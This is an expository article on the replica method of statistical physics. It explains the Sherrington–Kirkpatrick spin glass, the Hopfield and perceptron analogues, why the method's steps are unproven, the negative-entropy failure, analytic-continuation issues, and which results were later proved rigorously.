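# The replica method in spin glasses and neural networks: why it is called non-rigorous and what has been proved

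## Spin glasses, random couplings and the average that is hard to compute

The replica method is a calculation from statistical physics for predicting the average behaviour of large systems with fixed randomness. Physicists developed it in the 1970s to study spin glasses, magnetic alloys in which the interactions between atoms have random signs. Since the 1980s they have also used it on neural networks, where the randomness comes from the data. The method is called non-rigorous because several of its steps have no mathematical justification. Many of its answers are still correct, and mathematicians have proved a good number of them by methods that avoid these steps. The best-known example is Giorgio Parisi's 1980 formula for the free energy (defined below) of one of the simplest spin glasses. Francesco Guerra proved that the formula is an upper bound, and Michel Talagrand proved the matching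 lower bound, part of the work for which he received the 2024 Abel Prize.

### Spins, couplings and frustration

In the simplest models, a spin is a variable that equals +1 or −1, representing an atom's magnetic moment pointing up or down. In an ordinary magnet, two neighbouring spins have lower energy when they agree, so at low temperature most of them line up. In some alloys, a few magnetic atoms sit at random places in a non-magnetic metal, such as iron in gold or manganese in copper. Some pairs of spins then have lower energy when they agree, and others when they disagree. As the alloy cools, the spins freeze without forming a regular pattern.

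The coupling between two spins is a number that sets the strength and sign of their interaction. A positive coupling lowers the energy when the spins agree, and a negative one lowers it when they disagree. Random signs lead to frustration, which Castellani and Cavagna's *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians* defines by a loop of spins whose couplings multiply to a negative number. For example, if three spins have couplings +1, +1 and −1, no arrangement satisfies all three couplings, and six of the eight possible arrangements tie for the lowest energy. If all three couplings were positive, only two arrangements would tie, all up and all down. In a large system with many frustrated loops, the spins can settle in many different ways. The physicist Marc Mézard, in Europhysics News' *Nobel Prize 2024* (2024), explains the contrast in terms of information. An ordinary magnet can hold one bit (mostly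 up or mostly down), while a spin glass has many low-temperature states.

### The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model

The first standard model of a spin glass, by Sam Edwards and Philip Anderson, places the spins on a lattice and lets only neighbours interact. In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick dropped the lattice and let every spin interact with every other. Models without geometry are called mean-field models, and almost all the theorems are about them.

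The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick (SK) model has $N$ spins. A configuration $\sigma = (\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_N)$ assigns +1 or −1 to each, and its energy, or Hamiltonian, is

$$H_N(\sigma) = -\sum_{i<j}\frac{g_{ij}}{\sqrt N}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j ,$$

where the sum runs once over every pair of spins and the $g_{ij}$ are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. These numbers are the disorder. Chance sets them once, and they stay put while the spins fluctuate.

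The factor $1/\sqrt N$ keeps the energy per spin finite as $N$ grows. For one fixed configuration the sum has about $N^2/2$ independent terms, so with this factor the energy has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{N/2}$. The lowest of the $2^N$ Gaussian energies is much further from zero, at a distance proportional to $N$. Without the factor that distance would grow like $N^{3/2}$, and the energy per spin would have no finite limit.

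At inverse temperature $\beta$, and in an external magnetic field $h$, the system in equilibrium shows configuration $\sigma$ with probability

$$G_N(\sigma) = \frac{1}{Z_N}\,e^{-\beta H_N(\sigma) + h\sum_i \sigma_i}, \qquad Z_N = \sum_{\sigma} e^{-\beta H_N(\sigma) + h\sum_i \sigma_i}.$$

The distribution $G_N$ is the Gibbs measure, and the normalising sum $Z_N$ is the partition function. With no field, all configurations are equally likely at $\beta = 0$, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability shifts towards those with low energy. $G_N$ and $Z_N$ are random because they depend on the couplings.

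The quantity that most of the theory tries to compute is the free energy,

$$F_N = \frac1N\,\mathbb E \log Z_N ,$$

where $\mathbb E$ denotes the average over the disorder. Its importance comes from what one can read off it. The derivative of $\log Z_N$ with respect to $\beta$ is minus the mean energy. At low temperature it also gives the solution of an optimisation problem: with no field, as Montanari (2026), in *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning*, points out, $\frac1N\log Z_N$ divided by $\beta$ differs from the best attainable value of $-H_N/N$ by at most $(\log 2)/\beta$.

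All formulas from here on use these conventions, but other papers use different ones, which can change formulas by factors of 2 or $\sqrt2$. *Michel Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses* (Chatterjee, 2026) begins with the Hamiltonian above and absorbs $\beta$ into it a few pages later. *The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (Panchenko, 2012) sums over all ordered pairs $i, j$, which multiplies every energy by about $\sqrt2$. The critical inverse temperature without a field is $\beta = 1$ here and about 0.71 in Panchenko's units, and the lowest energy per spin is about −0.763 here and −1.079 in his. Montanari writes the weight as $e^{+\beta H}$, so he looks for maxima where physicists look for minima. Physicists also usually define the free energy as $-\frac{1}{\beta N}\log Z$, which reverses every inequality.

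### Overlaps

Two configurations $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ have the overlap

$$R_{1,2} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma^1_i\sigma^2_i .$$

It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if every spin differs, and near 0 if they agree on about half the spins. This one number settles how the energies of the two configurations are related. To see why, multiply the two energies and average over the couplings. Since the $g_{ij}$ are independent with mean 0, only products of a coupling with itself survive, and

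$$\mathbb E\big[H_N(\sigma^1)H_N(\sigma^2)\big] = \frac1N\sum_{i<j}(\sigma^1_i\sigma^2_i)(\sigma^1_j\sigma^2_j) = \frac N2\Big(R_{1,2}^2 - \frac1N\Big).$$

The last step holds because the same sum taken over all $i$ and $j$ equals $N^2R_{1,2}^2$, counts each pair twice and includes $N$ diagonal terms equal to 1. In a system of 1,000 spins, two configurations that differ in 100 places have overlap 0.8, and the correlation between their energies is about 0.64. If they differ in 500 places, the overlap is 0 and the energies are almost uncorrelated.

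The means and covariances of a family of Gaussian variables determine its entire distribution. The SK energies are $2^N$ Gaussian variables with mean zero, and the overlaps between configurations determine their covariances, so the overlaps determine the whole distribution. Panchenko gives this as the reason overlaps are central to the analysis. Overlaps also measure order in a spin glass, as the average spin does in an ordinary magnet. A frozen spin glass has no visible pattern against which to measure order, but one can draw two configurations independently from the same Gibbs measure and check whether they resemble each other.

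Mathematicians call such independent draws replicas. Physicists use the word differently. To find the average of $\log Z_N$, they work out the average of $Z_N^n$ for whole numbers $n$ and then let $n$ go to zero. The power $Z_N^n$ is the partition function of $n$ copies of the system with identical couplings, and these copies are the physicists' replicas. Chatterjee links the two usages by explaining that averaging $Z_N^n$ over the disorder leaves an expression in the mutual overlaps of the $n$ copies. The mathematicians' replicas involve no limit $n \to 0$ and nothing doubtful.

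### Quenched and annealed averages

The order of operations in $\mathbb E\log Z_N$ is what makes the free energy hard to compute. Averaging $Z_N$ first and taking the logarithm afterwards is far easier. For the SK model without a field it takes one line, because the average of the exponential of a Gaussian variable is elementary:

$$\frac1N\log\mathbb E Z_N = \log 2 + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\Big(1-\frac1N\Big).$$

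Physicists call this the annealed average and $\frac1N\mathbb E\log Z_N$ the quenched average, terms borrowed from metallurgy. The annealed average would be physically correct if the couplings changed as fast as the spins, but in a quenched system the couplings are fixed.

An example in *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) shows how far apart the quenched and annealed averages can be. Suppose that $Z$ equals $e^{-\beta N}$ with probability $1/N$ and $e^{-2\beta N}$ otherwise, and take $\beta = 1$ and $N = 100$. Then $\frac1N\log Z$ is −2 in 99 samples out of 100 and −1 in the other. The quenched average is $0.99\times(-2) + 0.01\times(-1) = -1.99$, close to the value in nearly every sample. But the average of $Z$ comes almost entirely from the rare sample, where $Z$ is $e^{100}$ times larger. The annealed average is therefore about −1.05, and as $N$ grows it tends to −1, the value in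 a vanishing fraction of samples. *High-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) derives in general how exponentially rare realisations can dominate the average of any quantity that is exponentially large in $N$ while contributing nothing to its typical value.

The logarithm can safely be averaged because it is self-averaging, meaning that $\frac1N\log Z_N$ is nearly the same for almost every sample when $N$ is large. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) defines a self-averaging observable as one whose difference from its mean shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. For a lattice, Castellani and Cavagna argue by dividing the material into many large blocks. The blocks' free energies are independent and the interfaces between them contribute little, so the fluctuations average out in the sum. This argument fails for the SK model because every spin is coupled to every other, but a standard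 inequality for functions of Gaussian variables bounds the variance of $\frac1N\log Z_N$ by $\beta^2/2N$. At $\beta = 1$ and $N = 10{,}000$, the standard deviation is at most about 0.007. A laboratory sample has far more spins, so the quenched average describes an individual sample.

The annealed average still gives an upper bound on the average that is hard to compute, because the logarithm is concave and Jensen's inequality therefore gives $\mathbb E\log Z_N \le \log\mathbb E Z_N$. The bound can be exact at high temperature but is poor at low temperature. At $\beta = 4$, the annealed formula for the SK model gives about 4.69, while the lowest energy quoted above implies that the free energy cannot exceed about 3.75.

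### Neural networks in the same frame

These definitions apply beyond magnets to any system with variables that fluctuate, random numbers that stay fixed and an energy that depends on both. Neural networks meet these conditions in two ways, depending on which part of the network fluctuates.

In the memory model that John Hopfield published in 1982, neurons take the place of spins. Each neuron is on or off, and the network has to store $P$ patterns, $\xi^1,\dots,\xi^P$, each of which is a configuration of the neurons. The coupling between neurons $i$ and $j$ is proportional to $\sum_\mu \xi^\mu_i\xi^\mu_j$, so it is strongly positive if the two neurons agree in most of the patterns. As the neurons update one by one, the energy $-\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\sigma_i\sigma_j$ falls until the network settles, ideally near a stored pattern. This energy function is the same as that of a magnet, and Hopfield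 knew the connection well, according to the Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024). If the patterns are random, the couplings are random too, and the model is a kind of spin glass.

The perceptron is a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. *Beyond storage capacity in a single model neuron* describes the change from Hopfield's network as a reversal of roles, in which the couplings, or weights, are no longer fixed but become the fluctuating variables, and the training examples become the disorder. The energy of a weight vector $w$ is the number of examples it misclassifies. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, weight vectors that make any errors stop contributing to the partition function $Z$, which becomes the number of weight vectors that fit the whole training set, or their volume if the weights are continuous. The physicist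 Elizabeth Gardner introduced this quantity. The overlap of two such vectors measures how similar they are.

| | SK model | Hopfield network | Perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuating variables | spins | neurons | weights |
| Disorder | couplings | stored patterns | training examples |
| Energy | sum over pairs of spins | sum over pairs of neurons | number of training errors |
| Typical question | What is the lowest energy? | How many patterns can the network recall? | How many examples can the weights fit? |

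The same problem with averages arises in neural networks. *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks* (Malatesta, 2023) notes that Gardner's volume is a product of many random factors, so its mean and most probable value differ. For $N$ weights restricted to ±1 and $P$ random inputs with coin-flip labels, any given weight vector gets all the labels right with probability $2^{-P}$, so the expected number of solutions is $2^{N-P}$. A typical training set therefore has no solution when there are more examples than weights. When there are fewer, the expected number is exponentially large, but a typical training set may still have no solution because a few unusual training sets can account for the whole average. Finding the threshold above which a typical training set has no solution therefore requires the quenched average.

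Often the labels come from a second network with random weights, called the teacher, rather than from coin flips. In this teacher–student model, the question is how well the first network, the student, predicts the teacher's labels on new inputs. The disorder now carries information about the teacher's weights, which the student must infer. In the Bayesian version, the Gibbs measure is the posterior distribution of the teacher's weights given the data.

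### What counts as a proof

A theorem in this field establishes that, for a model specified down to the distribution of its random numbers, some quantity converges to a stated value as $N$ goes to infinity. For the free energy of the SK model, this involves separate claims of very different difficulty. In Montanari's account, it is elementary to show that $\frac1N\log Z_N$ stays close to its mean. It is much harder to prove that the mean has a limit, and finding the value of that limit is a separate problem. Without a rate of convergence, a limit theorem guarantees nothing about a system of 1,000 spins.

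Proving that the replica method gives the right answer is different from justifying the method. Justifying it would require showing that its steps are legitimate, including the passage from whole numbers $n$ to zero. Proving an answer only requires reaching the same formula by some sound route, and nearly all the progress has been of this kind. Chatterjee writes of a rigorous programme that had to replace the formal manipulations "by inequalities and limits". A proof for the SK model therefore makes a replica calculation for another model more believable, but does not prove that calculation's result. In *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists*, Montanari and Sen (2024) keep the distinction clear by reserving the word "theorem" for proved results, and they teach the non-rigorous techniques on examples where a rigorous argument reaches the same conclusion.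 They still recommend learning both rigorous and non-rigorous techniques, because the physicists' techniques, properly used, give the correct answer with much less work and apply more widely.

For neural networks, it also matters whether the model resembles the networks people train. A theorem about a perceptron with independent Gaussian inputs covers only that case, and photographs or sentences are not independent Gaussian numbers. Most networks in use also have more than one layer. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) review four decades of replica results on simple architectures in *Neural networks*, and concede that such computations apparently fall short of describing how deep networks learn in general.

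## The replica calculation and its unproved steps, 1971 to 1979

The replica method replaces the average of a logarithm with averages of powers, which are easier to compute. For a positive number $Z$ and a small real number $n$, the power $Z^n = e^{n\log Z}$ is approximately $1+n\log Z$. Averaging over the disorder gives the identity

$$\mathbb E\log Z_N=\lim_{n\to0}\frac{\mathbb E Z_N^n-1}{n}=\lim_{n\to0}\frac1n\log\mathbb E Z_N^n .$$

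This is sound as long as $N$ is fixed and $n$ takes real values. Starr (2006) shows in *Parisi's Ansatz* that $\mathbb E Z_N^n$ is then an analytic function of $n$, and that the slope of its logarithm at $n=0$ is $\mathbb E\log Z_N$.

The earlier two-valued example, in which one sample in a hundred dominates the average of $Z$, can serve as a check. Its quenched average at $N=100$ was −1.99. As $n$ decreases, the rare sample loses its dominance and $\frac{1}{nN}\log\mathbb E Z^n$ approaches this value, falling from −1.05 at $n=1$ to −1.46 at $n=0.1$ and −1.98 at $n=0.01$.

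Nobody knows how to compute $\mathbb E Z_N^n$ directly for fractional $n$ in a model like SK, but it is feasible for whole numbers. The method therefore derives a formula at $n=1,2,3,\dots$ and then uses it near $n=0$.

### From rubber to spin glasses

*From the replica trick to the replica symmetry breaking technique* (Charbonneau, 2022) reports that the mathematician Frigyes Riesz used the identity in a letter to G. H. Hardy, and that it later appeared in a 1934 book on inequalities. Physicists rediscovered it around 1970. Mark Kac applied it to the vibrations of a chain with random masses and thought the step from whole to real $n$ "extremely reasonable". His postdoc Ta-Feng Lin checked that it agreed with an older method. In 1971, Sam Edwards used it for rubber, whose cross-links sit in random but fixed places, and assumed that his formula could be expanded for small $n$.

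Philip Anderson brought Edwards the problem of spin glasses in 1974, and the two then developed their lattice model. Sherrington then wanted to test Edwards's approximations on a mean-field model, which he expected to be exactly solvable. He and Kirkpatrick published the model in *Solvable model of a spin-glass* (1975).

### Averaging makes the copies interact

For a whole number $n$, the power $Z_N^n$ is a sum over $n$ configurations, $\sigma^1,\dots,\sigma^n$, which all have the same couplings:

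$$\mathbb E Z_N^n=\sum_{\sigma^1,\dots,\sigma^n}\mathbb E\exp\Big(\frac{\beta}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i<j}g_{ij}\sum_{a=1}^n\sigma_i^a\sigma_j^a+h\sum_{a=1}^n\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i^a\Big).$$

Each coupling $g_{ij}$ now appears in the exponent multiplied by a fixed number $t$, and the average of $e^{tg}$ for a standard Gaussian $g$ is $e^{t^2/2}$. Here $t$ contains a sum over the copies, so squaring it produces products of pairs of copies. Collecting these products gives

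$$\mathbb E Z_N^n=e^{-\beta^2n^2/4}\sum_{\sigma^1,\dots,\sigma^n}\exp\Big(N\Big[\frac{n\beta^2}{4}+\frac{\beta^2}{2}\sum_{a<b}R_{a,b}^2\Big]+h\sum_{a,i}\sigma^a_i\Big),$$

where $R_{a,b}$ is the overlap of copies $a$ and $b$. The random couplings have disappeared. In exchange the copies, which were independent for given couplings, now interact, and the sum favours sets of copies with large overlaps.

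The squared overlaps still tie together spins at different sites. A Gaussian integral, which physicists call the Hubbard–Stratonovich transformation, replaces each square by a linear term at the price of one new variable $q_{ab}$ for each pair of copies. The sum over spins then splits into $N$ identical factors, one per site, and up to factors that do not matter for large $N$,

$$\mathbb E Z_N^n\approx\int e^{N\Phi_n(q)}\,dq,$$

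$$\Phi_n(q)=\frac{n\beta^2}{4}-\frac{\beta^2}{2}\sum_{a<b}q_{ab}^2+\log\sum_{s\in\{-1,1\}^n}\exp\Big(\beta^2\sum_{a<b}q_{ab}s_as_b+h\sum_a s_a\Big).$$

The numbers $q_{ab}$ form a symmetric $n\times n$ matrix. When $N$ is large, almost all of the integral comes from matrices near the one that maximises $\Phi_n$, so $\frac1N\log\mathbb E Z_N^n$ tends to the maximum value of $\Phi_n$. Physicists call this the saddle-point method. At the maximum, $q_{ab}$ is the typical overlap between copies $a$ and $b$. For $n=1$ there are no pairs of copies, and the formula reduces to the annealed average.

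Every step up to this point has a proof. Starr derives the same maximum as a theorem for every whole number $n$, in lecture notes that mark where the argument stops being rigorous.

### The symmetric guess and the limit of zero copies

Sherrington and Kirkpatrick assumed that all the off-diagonal entries of the matrix equal a single number $q$, which is called replica symmetry (RS). The assumption looks natural because the copies are interchangeable, but this does not prove it, since a function that treats its variables alike can have its maximum where they differ.

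With all entries equal, the sum over pairs in the last term becomes $\frac{\beta^2q}{2}\big[(\sum_a s_a)^2-n\big]$. A second Gaussian integral, over a standard Gaussian variable $z$, removes this square as well, and

$$\Phi_n(q)=\frac{n\beta^2}{4}-\frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,q^2-\frac{n\beta^2q}{2}+\log\mathbb E_z\big[2\cosh(\beta\sqrt q\,z+h)\big]^n .$$

The size of the matrix now enters only through the number $n$, and nothing in the formula prevents one from setting $n=0.3$. Dividing by $n$ and letting $n$ go to zero gives the RS formula for the free energy,

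$$\mathrm{RS}(q)=\frac{\beta^2}{4}(1-q)^2+\mathbb E_z\log\big[2\cosh(\beta\sqrt q\,z+h)\big].$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives the equation

$$q=\mathbb E_z\tanh^2(\beta\sqrt q\,z+h).$$

Without a field, $q=0$ is the only solution for $\beta\le1$, and the formula gives the annealed value $\log 2+\beta^2/4$. For $\beta>1$ a positive solution appears, as expected if the spins are frozen.

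The number of pairs among $n$ copies, $n(n-1)/2$, is negative when $n$ is between 0 and 1. At $n=\frac12$, for example, it is $-\frac18$. The term in $q^2$ then changes sign, and the solution sought as a maximum at whole $n$ becomes a minimum. For $\beta>1$ and no field, the positive solution is a minimum of $\mathrm{RS}(q)$. Maximising would select $q=0$ and give the annealed value again, which is too high at low temperature.

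Starr explains the reversal in the spirit of Parisi, who first proposed it, by noting that the function $t^n$ is convex for $n>1$ and concave for $0<n<1$. This is an analogy, not a proof. Guerra gave a better reason much later by proving that $\mathrm{RS}(q)$ is an upper bound on the free energy for every $q$, so its smallest value is the best of these bounds.

### A negative entropy

The solution fails at low temperature. Take $h=0$ and let $\beta$ go to infinity. The equation for $q$ gives $1-q\approx\sqrt{2/\pi}/\beta$, and substituting this into the RS formula yields

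$$\mathrm{RS}(q)=\beta\sqrt{\frac2\pi}-\frac1{2\pi}+\text{terms that vanish as }\beta\to\infty .$$

In these units the free energy per spin equals the entropy minus $\beta$ times the energy. The predicted ground-state energy is therefore $-\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx-0.798$ per spin, and the predicted entropy at zero temperature is $-1/(2\pi)\approx-0.159$.

The entropy of a probability distribution over discrete configurations cannot be negative. At zero temperature it is the logarithm of the number of lowest-energy configurations, and there is always at least one. For 100 spins, an entropy of −0.159 per spin would imply that this number is about $e^{-16}$, or one ten-millionth. The formula also gives a lower energy than any configuration attains, though this error is less obvious. Kirkpatrick and Sherrington's numerical minimisation pointed to a minimum of about −0.76 per spin.

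Sherrington and Kirkpatrick noticed the negative entropy before they submitted the paper. David Thouless, who refereed it, first suspected a mistake and had the calculation checked, but the check found none. Charbonneau quotes a letter in which Thouless attributed the negative entropy to the assumption that all the overlaps are equal, and added, "Hard to argue about this when n is zero, however." In 1978, Thouless and Jairo de Almeida showed that the symmetric solution, which rests on this assumption, is unstable at low temperature. Parisi introduced his scheme for breaking the symmetry in 1979. The symmetric assumption was one of several steps that lacked a justification.

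| Step | Status for the SK model |
|---|---|
| The identity for $\mathbb E\log Z_N$, at fixed $N$ and real $n$ | exact |
| The limit of $\frac1N\log\mathbb E Z_N^n$ for whole $n$ | proved |
| Using the formula for whole $n$ near $n=0$ | no justification; whole-number values alone do not fix the answer |
| Letting $N\to\infty$ before $n\to0$ | proved, if one has the true values at real $n$ |
| Setting all overlaps equal | a guess, which gives a wrong answer at low temperature |
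| Minimising where whole $n$ calls for a maximum | a rule of thumb within the method |

### From whole numbers to real ones

A function's values at the whole numbers do not in general determine it between them. Adding a multiple of $\sin 2\pi n$ to $\mathbb E Z^n$ changes nothing at whole $n$ but alters the slope at zero, which the method needs. Tanaka (2007) points out in *レプリカ法における解析接続について*, a Japanese survey of analytic continuation in the replica method, that this altered function could be ruled out because it no longer gives the moments of any positive random variable. For moments, $|\mathbb E Z^{u+iv}|$ never exceeds $\mathbb E Z^u$, whereas $\sin 2\pi n$ grows exponentially in the imaginary direction.

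Carlson's theorem gives conditions under which a function's values at whole numbers determine it. Suppose two functions are analytic in the half-plane where the real part of $n$ is positive, are continuous up to its edge, and grow more slowly than $e^{c|n|}$ for some $c<\pi$. If they agree at $n=0,1,2,\dots$, they are the same function. The bound on $c$ is needed because $\sin\pi n$ vanishes at every whole number and grows like $e^{\pi|n|}$ along the imaginary axis. For moments of a positive variable, Tanaka shows that a weaker condition suffices, under which $\mathbb E Z^n$ may grow like $e^{kn}$ for any constant $k$.

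The SK model violates even the weaker condition. Without a field, $Z_N$ is at least as large as any single term $e^{-\beta H_N(\sigma)}$ in its sum, and the energy of a fixed configuration is Gaussian with variance $(N-1)/2$. Hence

$$\mathbb E Z_N^n\ge\exp\Big(\frac{\beta^2(N-1)}{4}\,n^2\Big),$$

and an exponential of $n^2$ eventually outgrows $e^{kn}$ for every $k$.

Failing the condition of a theorem does not prove that the conclusion fails, but for growth of this kind there are explicit counterexamples. Let $Y$ be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 10, and let $Z=e^Y$. Then $\mathbb E Z^n=e^{5n^2}$. Now multiply the density of $Y$ by $1+\sin(2\pi y/10)$. The result is never negative and still integrates to 1, so it is the density of another random variable, whose moments are

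$$\mathbb E Z^n=e^{5n^2}\Big(1+e^{-2\pi^2/10}\sin2\pi n\Big).$$

The sine is zero at every whole number $n$, so the two variables have the same whole-number moments. But the slope at $n=0$, which is the mean of $\log Z$, is 0 for the original variable and $2\pi e^{-2\pi^2/10}\approx0.87$ for the altered one. The whole-number moments therefore do not determine the mean of $\log Z$.

The construction goes back to the statistician C. C. Heyde, whose version has variance 1 and shifts the mean by less than two parts in a hundred million. Tanaka applies it to a magnet of two spins with one random coupling $J$, for which $Z=4\cosh J$. If $J$ is Gaussian with nonzero mean, altering its density in the same way changes the average of $\log Z$ but none of the integer moments of $Z$.

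These examples rule out a general justification of the method, but they do not by themselves explain the negative entropy. For a Gaussian of variance $s^2$ the shift is $2\pi e^{-2\pi^2/s^2}$, which never exceeds $2\pi$. In a spin glass $\log Z_N$ is proportional to $N$, so a shift of that size would vanish from the free energy per spin as $N$ grows. The RS ground-state energy, by contrast, is off by about 0.035 per spin.

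### Which limit comes first

The identity requires taking $n\to0$ at fixed $N$, and only then $N\to\infty$. The saddle-point method requires a large $N$ from the start, so the calculation takes the limits in the opposite order, which can change the result. In the two-valued example, let $Z$ be $e^{-N}$ with probability $1/N$ and $e^{-2N}$ otherwise. Taking $n\to0$ first gives −2 as $N$ grows. Taking $N\to\infty$ first gives −1, because for any fixed $n>0$, however small, the rare sample dominates the average once $N$ is large enough.

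Van Hemmen and Palmer (1979), in *The replica method and solvable spin glass model*, examined both doubtful operations for the SK model. They proved that the limits can be exchanged, and attributed the unphysical result to the non-uniqueness of the step from whole to real $n$. Their proof uses the convexity of $\frac1N\log\mathbb E Z_N^n$ in real $n$. A limit of convex functions is convex, and the slopes converge wherever the limit has no kink. In the two-valued example, the limit has a kink at $n=0$, with slope −2 on the left and −1 on the right.

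A standard concentration inequality for functions of Gaussian variables shows directly that the SK model has no such kink. For every $N$ and every real $n$,

$$0\le\frac1N\log\mathbb E Z_N^n-nF_N\le\frac{\beta^2n^2}{4}.$$

Dividing by a positive $n$ leaves an error of at most $\beta^2n/4$ for any system size. For example, the error is at most 0.01 when $\beta=2$ and $n=0.01$. *The thermodynamic limit and the replica method for short-range random systems* (van Hemmen and Palmer, 1982) extended the exchange of limits to models in which only nearby spins interact.

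Not all physicists have accepted this diagnosis. In *Replica Theory and Spin Glasses* (2014), notes from lectures Parisi gave in 2013, Morone, Caltagirone and colleagues attribute the problems to the exchange of limits and do not regard the uniqueness of the continuation as a real concern.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. The theorem about exchanging limits concerns the true function of real $n$. In practice one has only the limiting formula at whole $n$, which may stop being valid somewhere between 1 and 0. Ogure and Kabashima (2008), in *On analyticity with respect to the replica number in random energy models*, worked out a case where this happens. In a random energy model, each of the $2^N$ configurations receives an independent random energy. They let the energies take only finitely many values between $-M/2$ and $M/2$, with $M=\alpha N$. This makes $Z$ bounded, so by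 Carlson's theorem the continuation is unique at every finite $N$.

They found an exact expression for $\mathbb E Z^n$ at finite $N$ and followed it as $N$ grew. At low temperature, for $\alpha>1$, the limit at whole $n$ is

$$\log2+\alpha\log\cosh\frac{n\beta}{2}.$$

This corresponds to all $n$ copies sitting in the same configuration. Continued to $n=0$, the formula gives $\log2$, but the correct value is 0 because $Z^0=1$. The formula is valid only down to $n_c=\beta_c/\beta$, where $\beta_c$ is the inverse temperature at which the model freezes. Below $n_c$, the true function is a straight line through zero. At twice the freezing $\beta$, the change occurs at $n=\frac12$, so it cannot be detected by calculating at $n=1,2,3,\dots$. Ogure and Kabashima conclude that in these models replica symmetry breaking originates from the loss of analyticity rather than from a choice between several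 continuations.

The same point weakens van Hemmen and Palmer's explanation for the SK model. If the Gaussian couplings are replaced by ±1 coin flips, $Z_N$ is bounded at each $N$, so its integer moments determine the continuation. Yet the limiting formula at integer $n$ does not change, and the replica-symmetric calculation still gives a negative entropy. *Role of the Finite Replica Analysis in the Mean-Field Theory* (2015) makes the corresponding argument for another system with bounded couplings, where the only remaining question is whether analyticity breaks down as $N\to\infty$. Non-uniqueness is a gap in the logic, but it is unlikely to have caused the negative entropy found in 1975.

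### Has the method ever given a wrong final answer?

Defenders of the replica method often say that it has matched the exact solution wherever one was available. The 1975 result is an exception, unless one counts only the version that Parisi later corrected. A harder test comes from random matrices, which physicists use to model the energy levels of disordered metals.

In 1985 Jac Verbaarschot and Martin Zirnbauer used replicas to compute how the eigenvalues of a large random Hermitian matrix are correlated, a problem with a known exact solution. In this calculation, powers of a determinant replace $Z^n$. The method takes the power to zero, starting from positive powers in one version (fermionic replicas) and negative powers in the other (bosonic replicas). According to *Another Critique of the Replica Trick* (Zirnbauer 1999), the two versions gave different answers, and both were correct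 only at energy differences much larger than the typical gap between eigenvalues.

Zirnbauer shows the difficulty with a simpler quantity, the density of eigenvalues, which can be found from the jump in the average of $\operatorname{Tr}(z-H)^{-1}$ as $z$ crosses the real axis. The replica calculation multiplies the trace by $\det(z-H)^n$. For $n=1,2,3,\dots$ the determinant cancels the poles of the trace, so the product is a polynomial in $z$ and its jump is zero. At $n=0$ the jump should equal the density, which is not zero. The jump is zero at every positive integer $n$ whatever the density is, so the density has to be determined from other information.

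In 1999 Alex Kamenev and Marc Mézard, and separately Igor Yurkevich and Igor Lerner, obtained the missing oscillations in the correlations by including saddle points that break the symmetry between replicas. Zirnbauer objected that their sum over saddle points diverges for fractional $n$, so the continuation they used does not exist. They also had to keep some saddle points and discard others by a rule that does not follow from the positive powers. Zirnbauer attributed the exact agreement for complex Hermitian matrices to a geometric theorem under which the leading saddle-point approximation happens to have no error.

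In *Replica Approach in Random Matrix Theory*, Kanzieper (2009) attributes the early failures to continuing approximate results, and starts from exact ones instead. The averages at successive whole-number $n$ satisfy a chain of differential equations called the Toda lattice, and continuing these equations to $n=0$ reproduces the known answers in full. Whether the continuation to $n=0$ is unique remained an open question, which *Exact replica treatment of non-Hermitean complex random matrices* notes was not addressed by the first exact results from fermionic replicas.

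The claim of a perfect record therefore holds only if one excludes calculations later found to use the wrong saddle points or too crude an approximation. This makes it a poor guide when there is no exact solution to check the result against. The 1985 errors, however, concern fine detail, on the scale of the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues. The simplest symmetric assumption gives the correct overall density of eigenvalues, Wigner's semicircle, which Morone and colleagues derive both with and without replicas. The free energy per spin is a similarly coarse quantity. The SK failure is more worrying for calculations of such quantities because the leading term itself was wrong.

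### Kistler's reordering of the steps

Few mathematicians have tried to justify the method itself. In a 2003 book that Tanaka quotes, Talagrand found it difficult to see the method as more than "a way to guess the correct formula", and he did not think the search for a justification was promising. Parisi concedes in his *Nobel Lecture* (2023) that nobody can yet turn the original approach into a rigorous proof.

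In *Solving spin systems* (2021), Nicola Kistler attempts a partial repair of the replica calculation by using the same operations in a different order, so that no powers of $Z_N$ appear. With the couplings fixed, Kistler applies the Gaussian integral directly to the interaction between spins and then sums over the spins. Ordinarily this fails because the couplings have both signs and the integral requires a positive quantity. Kistler avoids this by completing squares, writing $\sigma_i\sigma_j=\frac12(\sigma_i+\sigma_j)^2-1$ for positive couplings and $-\sigma_i\sigma_j=\frac12(\sigma_i-\sigma_j)^2-1$ for negative ones.

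In the notation used here, the result is an exact formula for every $N$ and every choice of couplings:

$$Z_N=\exp\Big(-\frac\beta2\sum_i C_{ii}\Big)\;\mathbb E_X\prod_{i=1}^N2\cosh\big(h+\sqrt\beta\,X_i\big).$$

The $X_i$ are Gaussian variables with covariances $C_{ij}=g_{ij}/\sqrt N$ for $i\ne j$ and variances $C_{ii}=\sum_{k\ne i}|g_{ik}|/\sqrt N$. The variances are just large enough to guarantee that such variables exist. Writing each hyperbolic cosine as a sum over $\sigma_i=\pm1$ and averaging over $X$ verifies the formula. The product of hyperbolic cosines resembles the RS formula, but the $X_i$ are correlated through the actual couplings. The approach also covers the Hopfield network and lattice models, and Kistler sketches an extension to the perceptron.

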